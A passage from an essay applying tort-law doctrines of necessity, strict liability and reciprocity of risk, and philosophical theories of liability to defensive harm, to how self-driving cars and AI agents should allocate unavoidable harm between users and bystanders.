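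English law has since made at least one exception. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) describes the 2001 case of the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. Rosie depended on her sister's body to live. Separating them would certainly kill Rosie but give Gracie a 94 percent chance of survival. Without surgery, doctors expected both girls to die within months. The Court of Appeal allowed the operation, and one judge expressly relied on necessity. But Rosie was, through no fault of her own, preventing her sister's survival, and she would soon have died anyway. A court had also heard expert evidence beforehand, which isn't possible when an agent has to act within seconds.

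A person in danger may use a stranger's property if they pay for it, but may not deliberately kill a stranger, even if they offer to pay. The cases offer less guidance on deliberate injuries short of death. A person who endangers strangers in a panic may owe nothing, even if the same act would have been negligent or worse had they planned it. The permission to use property is not universal. Hale thought that in England a starving man who stole food was still a thief and could be hanged.

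### Does the emergency excuse cover an AI agent?

An AI agent may have to act as quickly as the cab driver did, but its developer had much longer to think. The philosopher Patrick Lin said that such choices in self-driving cars must be "thought about or programmed in advance" (World Economic Forum, *How self-driving cars can crash ethically*, 2016). Krauss gives the example of a car that meets a moose on the road. If the car hits the moose, its driver will probably die. If it swerves onto a sidewalk with a few people on it, the driver will live but one of the pedestrians may die. A human driver who swerved might well have an excuse, which raises the question of whether the car should have one too.

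The argument against extending this excuse to a self-driving car is fairly strong. Software doesn't panic, and the people who decided how the car would behave weren't in danger when they decided. Fletcher describes excuses as partly an expression of compassion for human failings under stress, and no one failed under stress here. Santoni de Sio concludes that if necessity only excused human weakness, it could never be permissible to instruct a machine in advance to harm anyone.

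A New York case about a bank seems to apply well to developers. A guard shot a bystander during a holdup, and according to vLex's *Emergency Doctrine*, the bank could not rely on the emergency doctrine because a bank would probably have anticipated a robbery. Carmakers likewise know that some of their cars will meet animals on the road. An excuse also leaves the rule against the act in place, so a designer can't sensibly design a product that relies on one. A company that trains every car it sells to swerve into pedestrians has adopted a policy, which needs a justification. Coleridge's worry about who decides also applies, since the company would be deciding on behalf of its own customers.

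On the other side, a person can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing the event itself. Judge Smith's dissent in *Lifson* gave the example of a bus driver who knew that cars often cut in front of buses at a particular junction, but whom the court had still allowed to plead an emergency when one car did so. People also prepare for emergencies, and nobody thinks that a driving lesson about skids takes away the excuse when a skid happens. Most AI agents don't have a written rule for each situation. Training gives them general tendencies, which then shape what they do in cases that no developer considered.

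A self-driving car may also have only half a second to act and an unclear picture from its sensors, so it can't predict the results of a swerve any better than a person could. The New York Court of Appeals (1991) considered a subway train that had hit a man who fell onto the tracks. An expert later calculated that the operator had had time to stop, but the court held that the calculation did not prevent the transit authority from asking the jury to consider the emergency. The same caution about hindsight seems right for an AI agent, because the correct choice will often look obvious from its logs after an accident.

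Nor does the law forbid every harm that someone has planned, as the case of the twins shows. Santoni de Sio imagines a programmer who instructs cars to push one doomed vehicle off a bridge if that is the only way to save several others. She decides about a type of accident and can't know who will be in the vehicle. He thinks this might protect her from a charge of intentional murder, though probably not from one of manslaughter. But he admits that the example is far-fetched, and on his first review of the cases he concludes that manufacturers could not easily justify targeting bystanders to prevent some other harm. (Germany has since written rules for unavoidable crashes.)

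The doctrine's idea about excitement does not apply to software, and its idea about time applies only to the agent's mistakes about the facts. If a car swerves because it misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, and no available system could have done better in half a second, it seems unfair to call anyone negligent. But if the car correctly identifies the pedestrian and swerves because it gives more weight to its passenger's life, lack of time does not explain the swerve. The maker built that preference into the car and has to defend it as a deliberate choice. Krauss takes self-preference seriously, asks whether owners should be able to switch it on, and thinks makers must at least tell buyers if the car might sacrifice them.

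Most agents that work on computers will rarely need the excuse, because they can usually stop and ask. They may also fail the doctrine's last condition, that the actor didn't create the emergency. If the disk in the earlier example is failing because the agent chose to copy everything at once, the emergency can't excuse what the agent does to the clinic's backups.

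## Why should the one who creates a risk bear its cost?

The judges in *Rylands* gave little reason for making two blameless mill owners pay, except that the owners had collected the water for their own purposes. Scholars have since offered two main kinds of reason. Economists argue that people make better choices when they must pay for the harm they do. Other writers argue that it is unfair to leave someone with the cost of a danger that another person created. Both arguments support strict liability for blasting, but they can support opposite choices by an AI agent when a bystander could prevent the harm more cheaply than the firm the agent works for.

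### From factory smoke to the cheapest precaution

The economic argument goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the English economist Arthur Pigou. A factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, but the owner doesn't pay their laundry bills, so the factory looks more profitable to its owner than it is for the town as a whole. If the owner had to pay for the damage, they would have a reason to fit a filter. Coase (1960) reports in *The Problem of Social Cost* that most economists who followed Pigou wanted to make the owner liable.

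Ronald Coase thought these economists were wrong to ask how to restrain the factory, because stopping the smoke to protect the neighbours harms the factory. He called the problem one "of a reciprocal nature", in which someone has to decide who may harm whom. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The noise had bothered nobody until the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen, so both of them contributed to the conflict. According to Essential Scholars (2023), Pigou implicitly assumed that the person who doesn't pollute has a right to be free from the harm, while Coase thought that it isn't always clear who has the right.

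Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two neighbours would settle on the cheapest solution, whichever of them had the legal right. The doctor could pay the confectioner to stop the noise, or the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with it. But bargaining usually costs something, and a blaster can hardly negotiate with everyone whose windows might break.

Guido Calabresi, a law professor, used this kind of reasoning to argue that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider. With blasting, this is usually the blaster, who decides when the charge goes off and how big it is. But in other cases it could be someone who didn't create the risk.

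In *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, Geistfeld (2014) quotes Calabresi as treating justice as "a veto or constraint" on what may be done to reduce costs. Geistfeld gives an example of why someone might want a veto. A community of 100 people can adopt a rule that makes everybody better off by 1 unit of welfare, or a rule that makes 99 people better off by 1.1 units each and one person worse off by 8. The second rule gives a total gain of 100.9 units, compared with 100 for the first, so a planner who looks only at the total will choose it.

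### Why careful blasters should still pay

Courts already use a form of cost-benefit reasoning to decide whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that negligence depends on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), a test now known as the Hand formula. Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that P is, more precisely, the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the accident.

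If courts always applied the formula correctly, the threat of a negligence claim would make a blasting firm take every worthwhile precaution. But the number of accidents also depends on how much of an activity people do, and Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that negligence does not control this.

Suppose a construction firm has to clear rock near some houses. It can blast, or it can use earth-moving machines, which are slower and cost more but don't shake the houses. Even if the firm blasts with all reasonable care, some walls will probably crack. Under a negligence rule, the neighbours pay for those cracks because the firm wasn't careless. The firm therefore leaves the cracks out when it compares the two methods, and it will blast on some sites where digging would have cost the firm and the neighbours less together. It can also leave the cracks out of the price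 it charges customers, so they order more blasting.

Under strict liability the firm pays for the cracks. It will still blast where the rock is hard and blasting saves a lot, but it will dig where the saving is smaller than the damage it expects blasting to do. It may turn down some jobs.

In theory, a court could rule that blasting at a particular site was negligent in itself, however carefully it was done. In practice, Shavell writes, such claims are uncommon, probably because courts don't know enough to say how much of an activity is too much. They also know too little to enforce care fully. A court can easily see whether a blasting firm put up a safety barrier, but it has trouble judging how well the firm trained its staff, assessed the rock or placed the charges. Under strict liability, the court needs to know little more than how much harm the blast did. The firm, which knows its own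 operations, decides which precautions are worth the money.

Liability also affects how careful victims are, because someone who expects full compensation has less reason to stay out of danger. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. For that, each side would have to bear the whole loss, but any damages the injurer pays reduce the victim's loss. He thinks it usually matters more to influence injurers, because they can do more to reduce the risk and because people who fear injury will look after themselves whatever the law is. He accepts that the second reason fails when only property is at risk. This exception is important here because an agent working in an office mostly threatens data, money and other people's time.

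An agent could avoid Shavell's dilemma, however, because weighing a harm in advance doesn't require anyone to pay damages. The firm's agent, for example, could cut off the dental clinic with an overnight burst. If the agent counts the clinic's possible loss in full when it chooses, the firm's choice reflects the whole cost. If the clinic also bears any loss that does occur, it still has a reason to keep a printed copy of its appointments. In principle this arrangement gives both sides better incentives than strict liability does, but it's much harder to call it fair to the clinic.

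### Risks that one side imposes

Economic analysis measures every cost on the same scale. Geistfeld (2003), in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, points out that this gives a pedestrian's interest in not being hit no special priority over a driver's convenience. Under this approach, if slower traffic costs drivers more than it saves in injuries, pedestrians should accept the injuries.

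Fletcher rejects this way of deciding who should pay. He thinks that the benefit of an activity to society has no bearing on whether its victim has a claim. His comparison of the flooded mine with the damaged dock was part of a general theory, in which a victim should be able to recover for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risks the victim imposes in return. Behind this is a principle of equal security, modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice: everyone has a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. (Coase called harm reciprocal because every conflict needs two parties. Fletcher calls a risk reciprocal only if both parties endanger each other to roughly the same degree.)

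Two people driving normally endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything if they collide. If one of them speeds through a red light, that driver adds a risk the other doesn't, and owes damages. A plane can fall on a house, but the householder poses no similar risk to the pilot, so the pilot should pay for damage on the ground even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the air endanger each other about equally, so one who hits the other's plane owes damages only if he was careless. Someone using explosives can crack a neighbour's walls, while nothing the neighbour ordinarily does poses a similar threat in return, so the person using explosives pays even when not at fault.

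Fletcher also allows excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. A Utah company's blasting once frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody could have been expected to anticipate this. Even when damages are owed, Fletcher thinks they tax a useful activity such as blasting without prohibiting it.

Fletcher lists motoring among the useful activities that impose nonreciprocal risks on people nearby, which suggests that even a careful driver should pay an injured pedestrian. American law generally requires the pedestrian to prove negligence. Shavell reaches the same conclusion as Fletcher by asking what would reduce accidents. He reports that vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015, and he wants drivers to be strictly liable to both groups, as they usually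 are in France and Germany.

Keating (1997) gives another argument from fairness, based on who profits, in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. He starts from an 1897 remark by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults, while the courts of his day mostly dealt with accidents from railways, factories and similar businesses. A delivery company with enough vans will injure some people every year, however good its drivers are. It can estimate the cost of those injuries and add it to the price of a delivery, which spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from the vans instead of leaving it with the few people injured.

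The case of the drunken sailor and the dry dock rests on the same idea. Keating thinks a company may owe payment even if the threat of liability would not have prevented any accidents. Fletcher distrusts arguments about spreading losses because he thinks liability should depend on what people have done, not on who they are. Keating accepts that condition but counts running the enterprise as something the company has done.

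Keating's argument applies best to a business that can spread the cost. A company that deploys thousands of agents can predict roughly how many outages they will cause and include the expected cost in its fee. A small firm that moves its records once every ten years can't spread the cost this way, and would need insurance or a deployer that covers the loss.

### How well does reciprocity survive its critics?

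Heidi Hurd's *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) is the most thorough attack on Fletcher's theory. Hurd argues that the central claim of his article is incoherent, though she also calls the article her favourite piece of legal scholarship.

Her main complaint about the theory's structure is about timing. If the unfairness lies in imposing an unequal risk, it starts when a neighbour brings home an ocelot, a medium-sized wild cat, and continues whether or not the ocelot bites anyone. On this theory, people should therefore pay for the risks they impose, through something like a tax, and not for injuries. Tort law compensates people only for injuries, so Fletcher seems to have explained a different institution. This is a serious problem for a theory of tort law, but much less of one for a theory of how agents should choose, because an agent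 always has to decide before anybody knows whether harm will follow and so needs a reason that applies to the risk itself.

Hurd also doubts that a risk which never turns into harm wrongs anyone. If someone hangs a safe over the pavement and a woman walks under it without noticing, she seems to have lost nothing as long as the safe stays up. But Hurd accepts that the person who hung it may be culpable. That is enough for a decision rule, since culpability gives the person a reason not to hang the safe.

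Her objection about comparing risks is harder to answer. She argues that a risk is only a judgement made from incomplete evidence. If physics fixes every event in advance, a bullet that misses by an inch never had any chance of hitting. Assessing a risk therefore requires deciding whose evidence should count, and for an agent the natural answer is the evidence it has or could reasonably get. The Hand formula also requires a probability, so her objection can't be a reason to prefer the economic approach.

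The comparison also requires sorting risks into kinds, and Hurd thinks any sorting is arbitrary. Ocelots that pounce from trees, safes on ropes, golfers and pigeon keepers all create "risks from above". Fletcher admitted that he had no precise test, and asked whether the risk from driving a car offsets the risk from riding a bicycle. He could instead compare the expected harm on each side, but then, as Hurd says, someone would have to add up the risks from everything each neighbour does, including the pond that might flood and the boomerang that a child might throw. That is hopeless as a general method. The difficulty matters less when the imbalance is obvious, as it is between a pilot and a householder, and perhaps the principle should be used only in such cases.

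Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues against the theory. He finds no compelling moral reason why reciprocity should matter, and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a contractor blasts a channel to protect a village from floods and cracks a villager's window. Only the contractor imposed a risk, but the channel protects the villager too. Or suppose the contractor warned everyone a week ahead, and the blast broke a crate of crystal that one villager had left balanced on a wall. The crystal didn't endanger the contractor, so reciprocity gives no reason to reduce the villager's claim, but it seems wrong to make the contractor pay for all of it.

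Examples like these show that reciprocity can't be the only thing that matters, but it may still matter. If avoidability decided everything, a blaster could tell a family to move out for a month whenever the rent cost less than a quieter method, and the family could fairly ask why they should be the ones to move.

Slavny later turned his two considerations into principles, which Fornaroli sets out in *Making Up for What?*, a review of Slavny's 2023 book. Under the Benefit Principle, people pay in proportion to what they gain from a risky activity. Under the Avoidance Principle, the party who could have avoided the risk at less cost pays. The first is close to Keating's view and the second to Calabresi's, although Slavny defends the Avoidance Principle as fair and not merely efficient, because people who disregard a risk they could have avoided at reasonable cost should bear what follows.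 In the clinic's case, the two principles may assign the cost to different parties, because the firm gains from the burst but the clinic may have a cheaper way to avoid the risk.

### Benefits to other people

If a firm stops blasting because it has to pay for the damage, the blasting was worth less than the damage, and the firm was right to stop. This is Shavell's convincing answer to the simple version of a common complaint, that strict liability discourages useful activities.

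The objection that strict liability discourages useful activity is stronger when the activity also helps people who don't pay for it. In one of Shavell's examples, a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to outsiders and brings them $1,000 of benefits. Ideally, the firm would pay $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $5,000 and does too little blasting, while under negligence a careful firm pays nothing and does too much. Shavell would combine strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy. This works in theory, but someone has to measure the benefit and pay the subsidy. Where nobody does, strict liability may hold back useful products, as Ramakrishnan fears with general-purpose AI models.

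An agent doesn't need a subsidy to consider benefits to strangers, because it can count them along with the harms. Suppose the overnight burst distributes a fix for free software that thousands of strangers rely on. An agent that counted only the harm to strangers might wrongly refuse to risk disrupting the clinic's morning.

As a matter of fairness, though, a benefit to thousands of strangers doesn't compensate the clinic. *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* quotes Keating's objection that cost-benefit analysis weighs harms and benefits on the same scale, while ordinary morality puts special weight on not harming people. *The Domain of Torts* argues that when the benefit of an activity is purely private, courts impose liability for nonreciprocal risks however large the benefit is. On that view, the firm's own saving would never excuse the damage to the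 clinic, though a benefit to the public might. This distinction seems sensible for an agent too, as long as not every saving for its customer counts as a benefit to the public.

### Where the two answers disagree about an agent

Suppose a receptionist could protect the clinic against an outage by spending five minutes printing the next day's appointments, while the separate machine would cost the firm several hundred pounds. On the economic view, the clinic is the cheapest cost avoider, so the agent should run the burst and the clinic should print the list. On Fletcher's view, the burst is a risk the firm imposes for its own convenience, and the clinic shouldn't have to guard against it. If the agent goes ahead, the firm owes the clinic compensation for any harm that results.

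The economic advice depends on the clinic knowing about the move. A receptionist who hasn't heard about it can't print the list at the right time, and printing one every night would take more than five minutes in total. So the agent has to count the effort of warning the clinic, and if it can't reach the clinic, the firm may be the party that can avoid the harm most easily. The agent also has to consider how the clinic will respond to a warning. Kaplan (2018) argues that economists have overlooked victims who protect themselves by passing the harm on to others. If the clinic sends its Monday patients to an already crowded hospital, that precaution takes the clinic little effort but burdens the hospital. Compensation then has an economic advantage, because a victim who expects to be paid has less reason to push the harm onto someone else.

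If the agent can contact the clinic and the firm agrees to pay, the best course is probably to warn the clinic and offer to cover the receptionist's time and any remaining loss. This often satisfies both views, because the clinic takes the cheap precaution and the firm, which gains from the move, pays.

The two views disagree more sharply when the firm won't pay. On the economic view, the agent should go ahead if the burst saves more than the harm it is expected to do, because the total cost is lower whoever bears it. On the fairness view, the act may be acceptable only if the clinic is compensated. Steel describes Keating's later account of strict liability as resting on conditional duties to compensate. An agent that knows nobody will compensate the clinic can't meet such a condition, so it might have to rent the separate machine even though the burst would cost less overall.

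When people impose similar risks on each other, Fletcher's principle can become the less demanding view. In another of Shavell's examples, farmers burn their fields and sometimes set fire to each other's land. Each could spend $100 a year on a precaution that would prevent $500 of losses per farmer, but no court could tell who had taken it. Fletcher would not impose strict liability because the risks are reciprocal, and without it every farmer may keep losing $500. Customers on a shared server could be in the same position if all their agents run overnight bursts. Fletcher's principle would give none of them a complaint, because each slows the others down about equally. An agent that counted the harm to the other customers would still wait its turn, and if every agent did, all the customers might be better off.

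## Is it fair to direct unavoidable physical harm at the person who created the risk?

Payment can't restore a pedestrian's crushed leg the way it can make up for a dental clinic's lost morning. So if fairness requires the person who created a risk to bear the injury too, someone has to direct the danger towards that person before the accident happens.

*Defensive and Remedial Liability* defends the view that the facts that make someone liable to pay compensation are the same as, or very similar to, the facts that make them liable to defensive force. If that is right, the case for making someone who uses explosives carefully pay for the walls they crack may also support sending an out-of-control car into a ravine with its owner inside. That conclusion is much harder to accept, because the owner may die without having done anything wrong.

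### Liability without blame

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, describes a man who looks after his car and always drives cautiously. One day, through freak circumstances, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she blows it up with the driver inside. (She has an explosive device, as pedestrians in philosophy papers usually do.)

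McMahan thinks the pedestrian may blow up the car because the driver is morally liable, which means he has lost his right against this particular harm and she wouldn't wrong him by inflicting it. This doesn't mean he deserves to die. If someone deserves a harm, there is a reason to inflict it even when nobody else is in danger, and liability gives no such reason. If the pedestrian could save herself by stepping aside, she would have to do that instead.

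On McMahan's account, the driver is liable because he chose to drive a heavy machine for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk that he would lose control of it. The pedestrian could also have prevented the conflict by staying at home, but only the driver did something that puts other people at risk. McMahan contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. That man isn't liable when he presses the button, because he has no way of knowing that a phone call could hurt anyone.

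McMahan compares his view to strict liability, but it goes further than the law does. He thinks tort law would be closer to justice if it made even a careful driver pay an injured pedestrian, though he accepts that changing the rule might have bad effects. His view also differs from Fletcher's when a runaway car heads for another motorist instead of a pedestrian. Both motorists took the same kind of risk by driving, so Fletcher would let each bear their own loss. McMahan thinks most people would still hold only the driver of the runaway car liable, because only that car now threatens anyone.

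McMahan calls the difference between the driver and the pedestrian "of comparatively slight moral significance". The difference decides who should die only because they can't divide the harm. If the pedestrian could save herself in a way that injured them both but killed neither, she might have to accept her share of the harm, particularly if her injury was minor. McMahan also admits that most people have only weak intuitions about the case.

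### Option luck and brute luck

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), Kauppinen draws on two philosophers who appeal to fairness to explain why even a blameless choice can count against the driver. Jonathan Quong argued in 2012 that if someone does something that could foreseeably hurt others, and the danger then arises, it is fair for that person to bear the harm if anyone can choose who suffers it. Kerah Gordon-Solmon finds it unfair to shift the burdens of one person's choices onto an innocent outsider.

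Both ideas resemble luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from circumstances people didn't choose, but not when they come from choices they are responsible for. Its supporters use a distinction that Ronald Dworkin drew in 1981. Option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person could have foreseen and declined, such as the risk of buying shares. Brute luck is all other luck, such as being hit by a meteorite. On this account, the driver has bad option luck, while a pedestrian hit by his car would have bad brute luck.

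A gamble counts as a choice only if the person could reasonably have refused it. Helen Frowe therefore adds the condition, which Kauppinen adopts, that people aren't responsible for creating a danger if every alternative would have placed an unreasonable burden on them or on others. For example, someone driving a heart attack patient to hospital has a full excuse if there is no other transport.

### Two sets of runners

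Kauppinen extends these ideas from self-defence to accidents, where a driver has to choose between people who aren't attacking anyone. He starts from a rule of minimising harm, but counts only harms serious enough to compete with each other. Suppose a driver must risk either starting a rock slide that would crush a thousand empty parked cars or leaving a cyclist with a lasting arm injury, and the risk is equally large either way. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide. But he thinks this rule gives way when some of the people in danger are responsible for that danger.

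In a case called Reckless, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. It's too late to brake, and Ricky can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though doing so would risk one life instead of three.

In Lost Runners, the three people in the road are marathon runners. A misleading sign sent them off the closed course, and they jumped a barrier in front of Billy's car, with every reason to think there was no traffic. The other person, Ned, is on his way back from lunch too. Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer towards Ned in this case, because none of the four is responsible for the danger and one death is better than three.

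The students and the marathon runners did the same thing physically. To separate them, Kauppinen sets out three conditions for being at least minimally responsible for a risky situation:

- the person was in a position to know that the act carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation;
- the person could have done something else without unreasonable cost to anyone;
- the person acted voluntarily.

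The marathon runners fail the condition about knowledge. If the students had been running from a terrorist attack, they would fail the one about alternatives.

According to Kauppinen, someone who meets all three conditions is liable to harm in an unavoidable accident if the risk can be shifted to them. He adds a presumption that anyone who can shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one must do so, ideally in proportion to how liable that person is, and must not shift it the other way. The presumption allows for exceptions. For example, a parent might not have to steer towards their own child, even if the child had caused the danger.

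He offers two further arguments for the rule. The first comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Almost anyone can object to a principle that directs danger at them, but the objection is weaker if they had a good chance to avoid the danger. The second is that people would have less reason to avoid creating danger if they ignored responsibility when dividing up accidental harm.

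Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports John Harris's objection to letting the software in cars "punish" certain people and condemn them to death. The objection seems relevant to Reckless. Kauppinen can answer that the students don't deserve to die and that nobody would have any reason to hurt them if the truck could stop. This is a fair answer about punishment, but three deaths are still out of proportion to a silly jump over a wall, and his verdict would be much harder to defend if there were ten students.

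### From the driver to the programmer

In Kauppinen's next case, the careful driver can choose who is harmed. Sherry is driving to a new lunch place when her car goes out of control and leaves the road, heading for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can let it hit him or steer into a ravine, where she will probably die. Sherry is liable to a low degree, since she knew that driving carries some risk and could have stayed at home. Peter isn't liable, because the chance that sunbathing in a park will force anyone into such a choice is negligible. Under Kauppinen's rule, Sherry should therefore steer into the ravine.

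But many philosophers believe in an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. It may be too demanding to require Sherry to kill herself for a stranger. Kauppinen leaves open whether she has this permission, but he thinks it would at most let her allow the car to carry on towards Peter, not steer at him to avoid the ravine.

Now suppose a stranger could steer Sherry's car by remote control. The stranger's own life isn't at stake, so the stranger has no such permission and must send the car into the ravine. Kauppinen thinks that a programmer is in the same position. In his main example, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and heads for Janey, a sunbather. The car's computer can only choose between hitting her and taking Jerry into a ravine, and either path carries a high risk of death. Kauppinen argues as follows:

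1. Even a careful user knows, or should know, that using a self-driving car may put an innocent person at risk of serious harm. If the alternatives aren't unreasonably costly, the user is at least minimally responsible for that choice.
2. Anyone responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So a careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the danger arises.
4. A sunbather in a park isn't liable to harm from traffic.
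5. If one of them must face the risk, and no catastrophe or special obligation is involved, a third party who can direct the risk must direct it at the liable person.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party to both of them.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or the larger share of it, at the user by default.

The argument from Sherry's case to Jerry's depends mostly on the claim that the programmer is a third party. Kauppinen supports this claim by assuming that the programmer has no special obligations to either person. A real carmaker has sold the car to one of them and probably advertised its safety, so it is not quite like the stranger with the remote control. Yet if Sherry may not steer at a sunbather to save her own life, neither may Jerry, and it's hard to see how he could give the company a permission he doesn't have himself.

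Jerry might prefer to choose the setting himself. Giuseppe Contissa and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that users should be able to adjust a car's ethics. Kauppinen would let users choose to sacrifice themselves, or decide for themselves when only minor harm is at stake, but he wouldn't let them guarantee their own survival at an innocent person's expense. He argues convincingly that Sherry faces almost certain death when she has to decide, while someone adjusting a car in a garage accepts only a tiny risk of dying, which people can be morally required to accept. Nyholm describes survey results suggesting that many people would still resist, since they wanted their own car always to save the person riding in it and other people's cars to minimise total harm.

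### A lottery between Jerry and Janey

Since Jerry has done so little to become liable, sending him into the ravine every time may give him more than his fair share of the risk. He and Janey can't share a single death, so Kauppinen suggests that the car might split the risk between them, taking the ravine with a probability of, say, 4/5 and hitting Janey with a probability of 1/5. In a thousand such crashes, the danger would fall on about 800 users and 200 bystanders. A human driver can't randomise like this in an emergency, but Kauppinen says it would be easy to build into a car.

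The figure 4/5 doesn't follow from the argument. The philosopher Shannon Brandt Ford argues that a defender must share the harm or risk equally with someone who isn't to blame for threatening them, if sharing allows both to survive, and that this duty weakens the more that person is to blame. Only one person can escape in Jerry's case, so Ford's condition isn't met. But if the idea were applied to chances of being harmed, a careful user's chance would be 1/2, and the chance would be higher for a user who had ignored a warning to have the brakes checked.

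The lottery also fits badly with Kauppinen's limit on what Sherry may do. In his example the car is already heading for Janey, so an unlucky draw means it does not turn away. If the car were heading for the ravine instead, an unlucky draw would make it turn and drive at a sunbather. Sherry may not do that, and Kauppinen assumes that cars should behave only in ways permissible for human drivers. The lottery therefore seems defensible only when the car is already on course to hit the bystander.

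### Was Jerry just unlucky?

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that users are responsible for the risk. As Kauppinen quotes them, the person whose car crashes "did not do anything different from any other user" and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because liability depends on a fair division of risk. Following Nyholm, he adds that a user is rather like a manager, who shares responsibility for what subordinates do.

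The reply deals with blame, but it leaves open why one user should bear all the harm if every user took the same gamble. Insurance could spread the financial cost of a broken neck among them, but not the injury itself. They can share the risk of injury, though, and a policy built into every car does this fairly well because each user accepts the same small chance of ending up in the ravine. This makes the rule easier to defend when it is applied by a programmer deciding in advance than by a bystander with an explosive device.

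Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, attacks the idea of option luck itself. Holding people to their choices doesn't determine which burdens should come with a choice. A society could announce that drivers will bear all the harm their driving causes, or that whoever suffers harm from careful driving will bear it. If everyone knew the rule, had equally good opportunities and could reasonably avoid the gambles, a luck egalitarian would have no objection to either rule. Under the second rule, walking near a road would be part of a gamble too.

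Burri also imagines a society in which everybody drives about equally often. The pedestrian in front of the car today drove to the cinema yesterday and would have made the same choice as the driver. They differ only in luck, like two investors who did the same research but bought different shares.

Burri argues that choosing a risky activity supports liability only if people have equal opportunities, can reasonably avoid the activity, know in advance that they will have to absorb the harm, and don't all impose similar risks on each other. There must also be some independent moral reason for the harm to fall on them. Burri thinks these conditions don't generally hold in the real world, and suggests that culpability is a better basis for liability to defensive harm.

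This is a strong objection to relying on fairness alone. But a carmaker can meet the knowledge condition by telling buyers how the car will behave. And Shavell's point that people do too much of a dangerous activity when others bear the harm is the kind of independent reason Burri asks for. The requirement that risks be one-sided is harder to meet, and it depends on who is nearby. It probably holds between the owner of a self-driving car and a child on a scooter, but may not hold between Jerry and Janey if she has her own car parked round the corner.

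Burri (2021), in *Defensive Liability*, notes that Quong's 2020 book no longer treats liability as a matter of justice in distributing harm. Quong now thinks a careful driver isn't liable at all, because everyone benefits from allowing careful driving, including people without cars who rely on buses and deliveries. Defenders of liability answer that the value of buses can't justify one person's trip to the cinema. They add that a pedestrian may have no right to stop that trip but still have a right not to bear the harm when it goes wrong. Separating the two rights seems correct, but it leaves open how much a careful driver must suffer to respect the second one.

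Burri agrees with Quong that liability is about enforcing rights. Suppose the pedestrian is 85 and has had a good life, while the driver is 30 and has only just begun to escape a very hard childhood. Overall fairness might favour saving the driver, yet few people would want to settle the driver's liability by comparing their life stories. On this view, a car doesn't need information about anyone's history. But the students in Reckless weren't about to violate Sven's rights, since only the truck could hit him. Kauppinen appeals to fair distribution to extend his argument from dangerous people to dangerous situations, so if Burri is right about liability, Kauppinen has to rely more on Scanlon's principle and on incentives.

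### The people who happen to be in the car

Suppose Jerry's six-year-old daughter is in the back seat. She didn't choose the trip, so she isn't responsible for the danger, and her claim not to be harmed is as strong as Janey's. McMahan (2018) argues that people who aren't responsible for a threat keep their right not to be killed, just as bystanders do. This covers the daughter even if she counts as part of the threat to Janey. If the daughter were alone in the car, Kauppinen's rule about shifting risk wouldn't apply and the car should minimise harm.

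The answer is less clear when Jerry's daughter is in the car with him. Steering into the ravine would endanger Jerry, who is liable, and his daughter, who isn't, while the other path would endanger only Janey. Jerry's liability is low, so it weakens his claim without cancelling it, which suggests that the car should protect the two people inside. But then Jerry is safer because he brought his daughter, and Janey is in more danger for a reason that has nothing to do with her. This may be unavoidable, since the alternative is to treat the child as if she had chosen the trip.

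Adults may also have had little choice. Burri describes a driver with a disability that makes walking painful, who dislikes driving because of the risks but would be much worse off without it. The condition Frowe sets might excuse this driver, and perhaps also a nurse on a night shift in a town with no buses. McMahan is sceptical, seeing no principled place to draw a line between an ambulance driver, a parent taking a child to the doctor, someone taking a sick dog to the vet and a philosopher on the way to give a talk. Since liability comes in degrees, reducing it gradually seems better than drawing a sharp line, but a car would need information about why its passenger was travelling, which raises problems of privacy and evidence.

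An empty delivery vehicle should take the ravine, because that damages only property, which the owner can pay for. A court can make a company in another city pay compensation, but an agent can direct a physical injury only at someone who is there. Suppose an agent loses control of a reactor and can release the toxic gas either into the control room or towards nearby houses. The operators accepted dangerous work for pay, so the families in the houses have the stronger claim to protection. But the owners, who chose to let software run the reactor and who profit from it, may be more responsible than either group, and the agent can't direct the gas at them because they aren't there.

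### Fairness against the number of deaths

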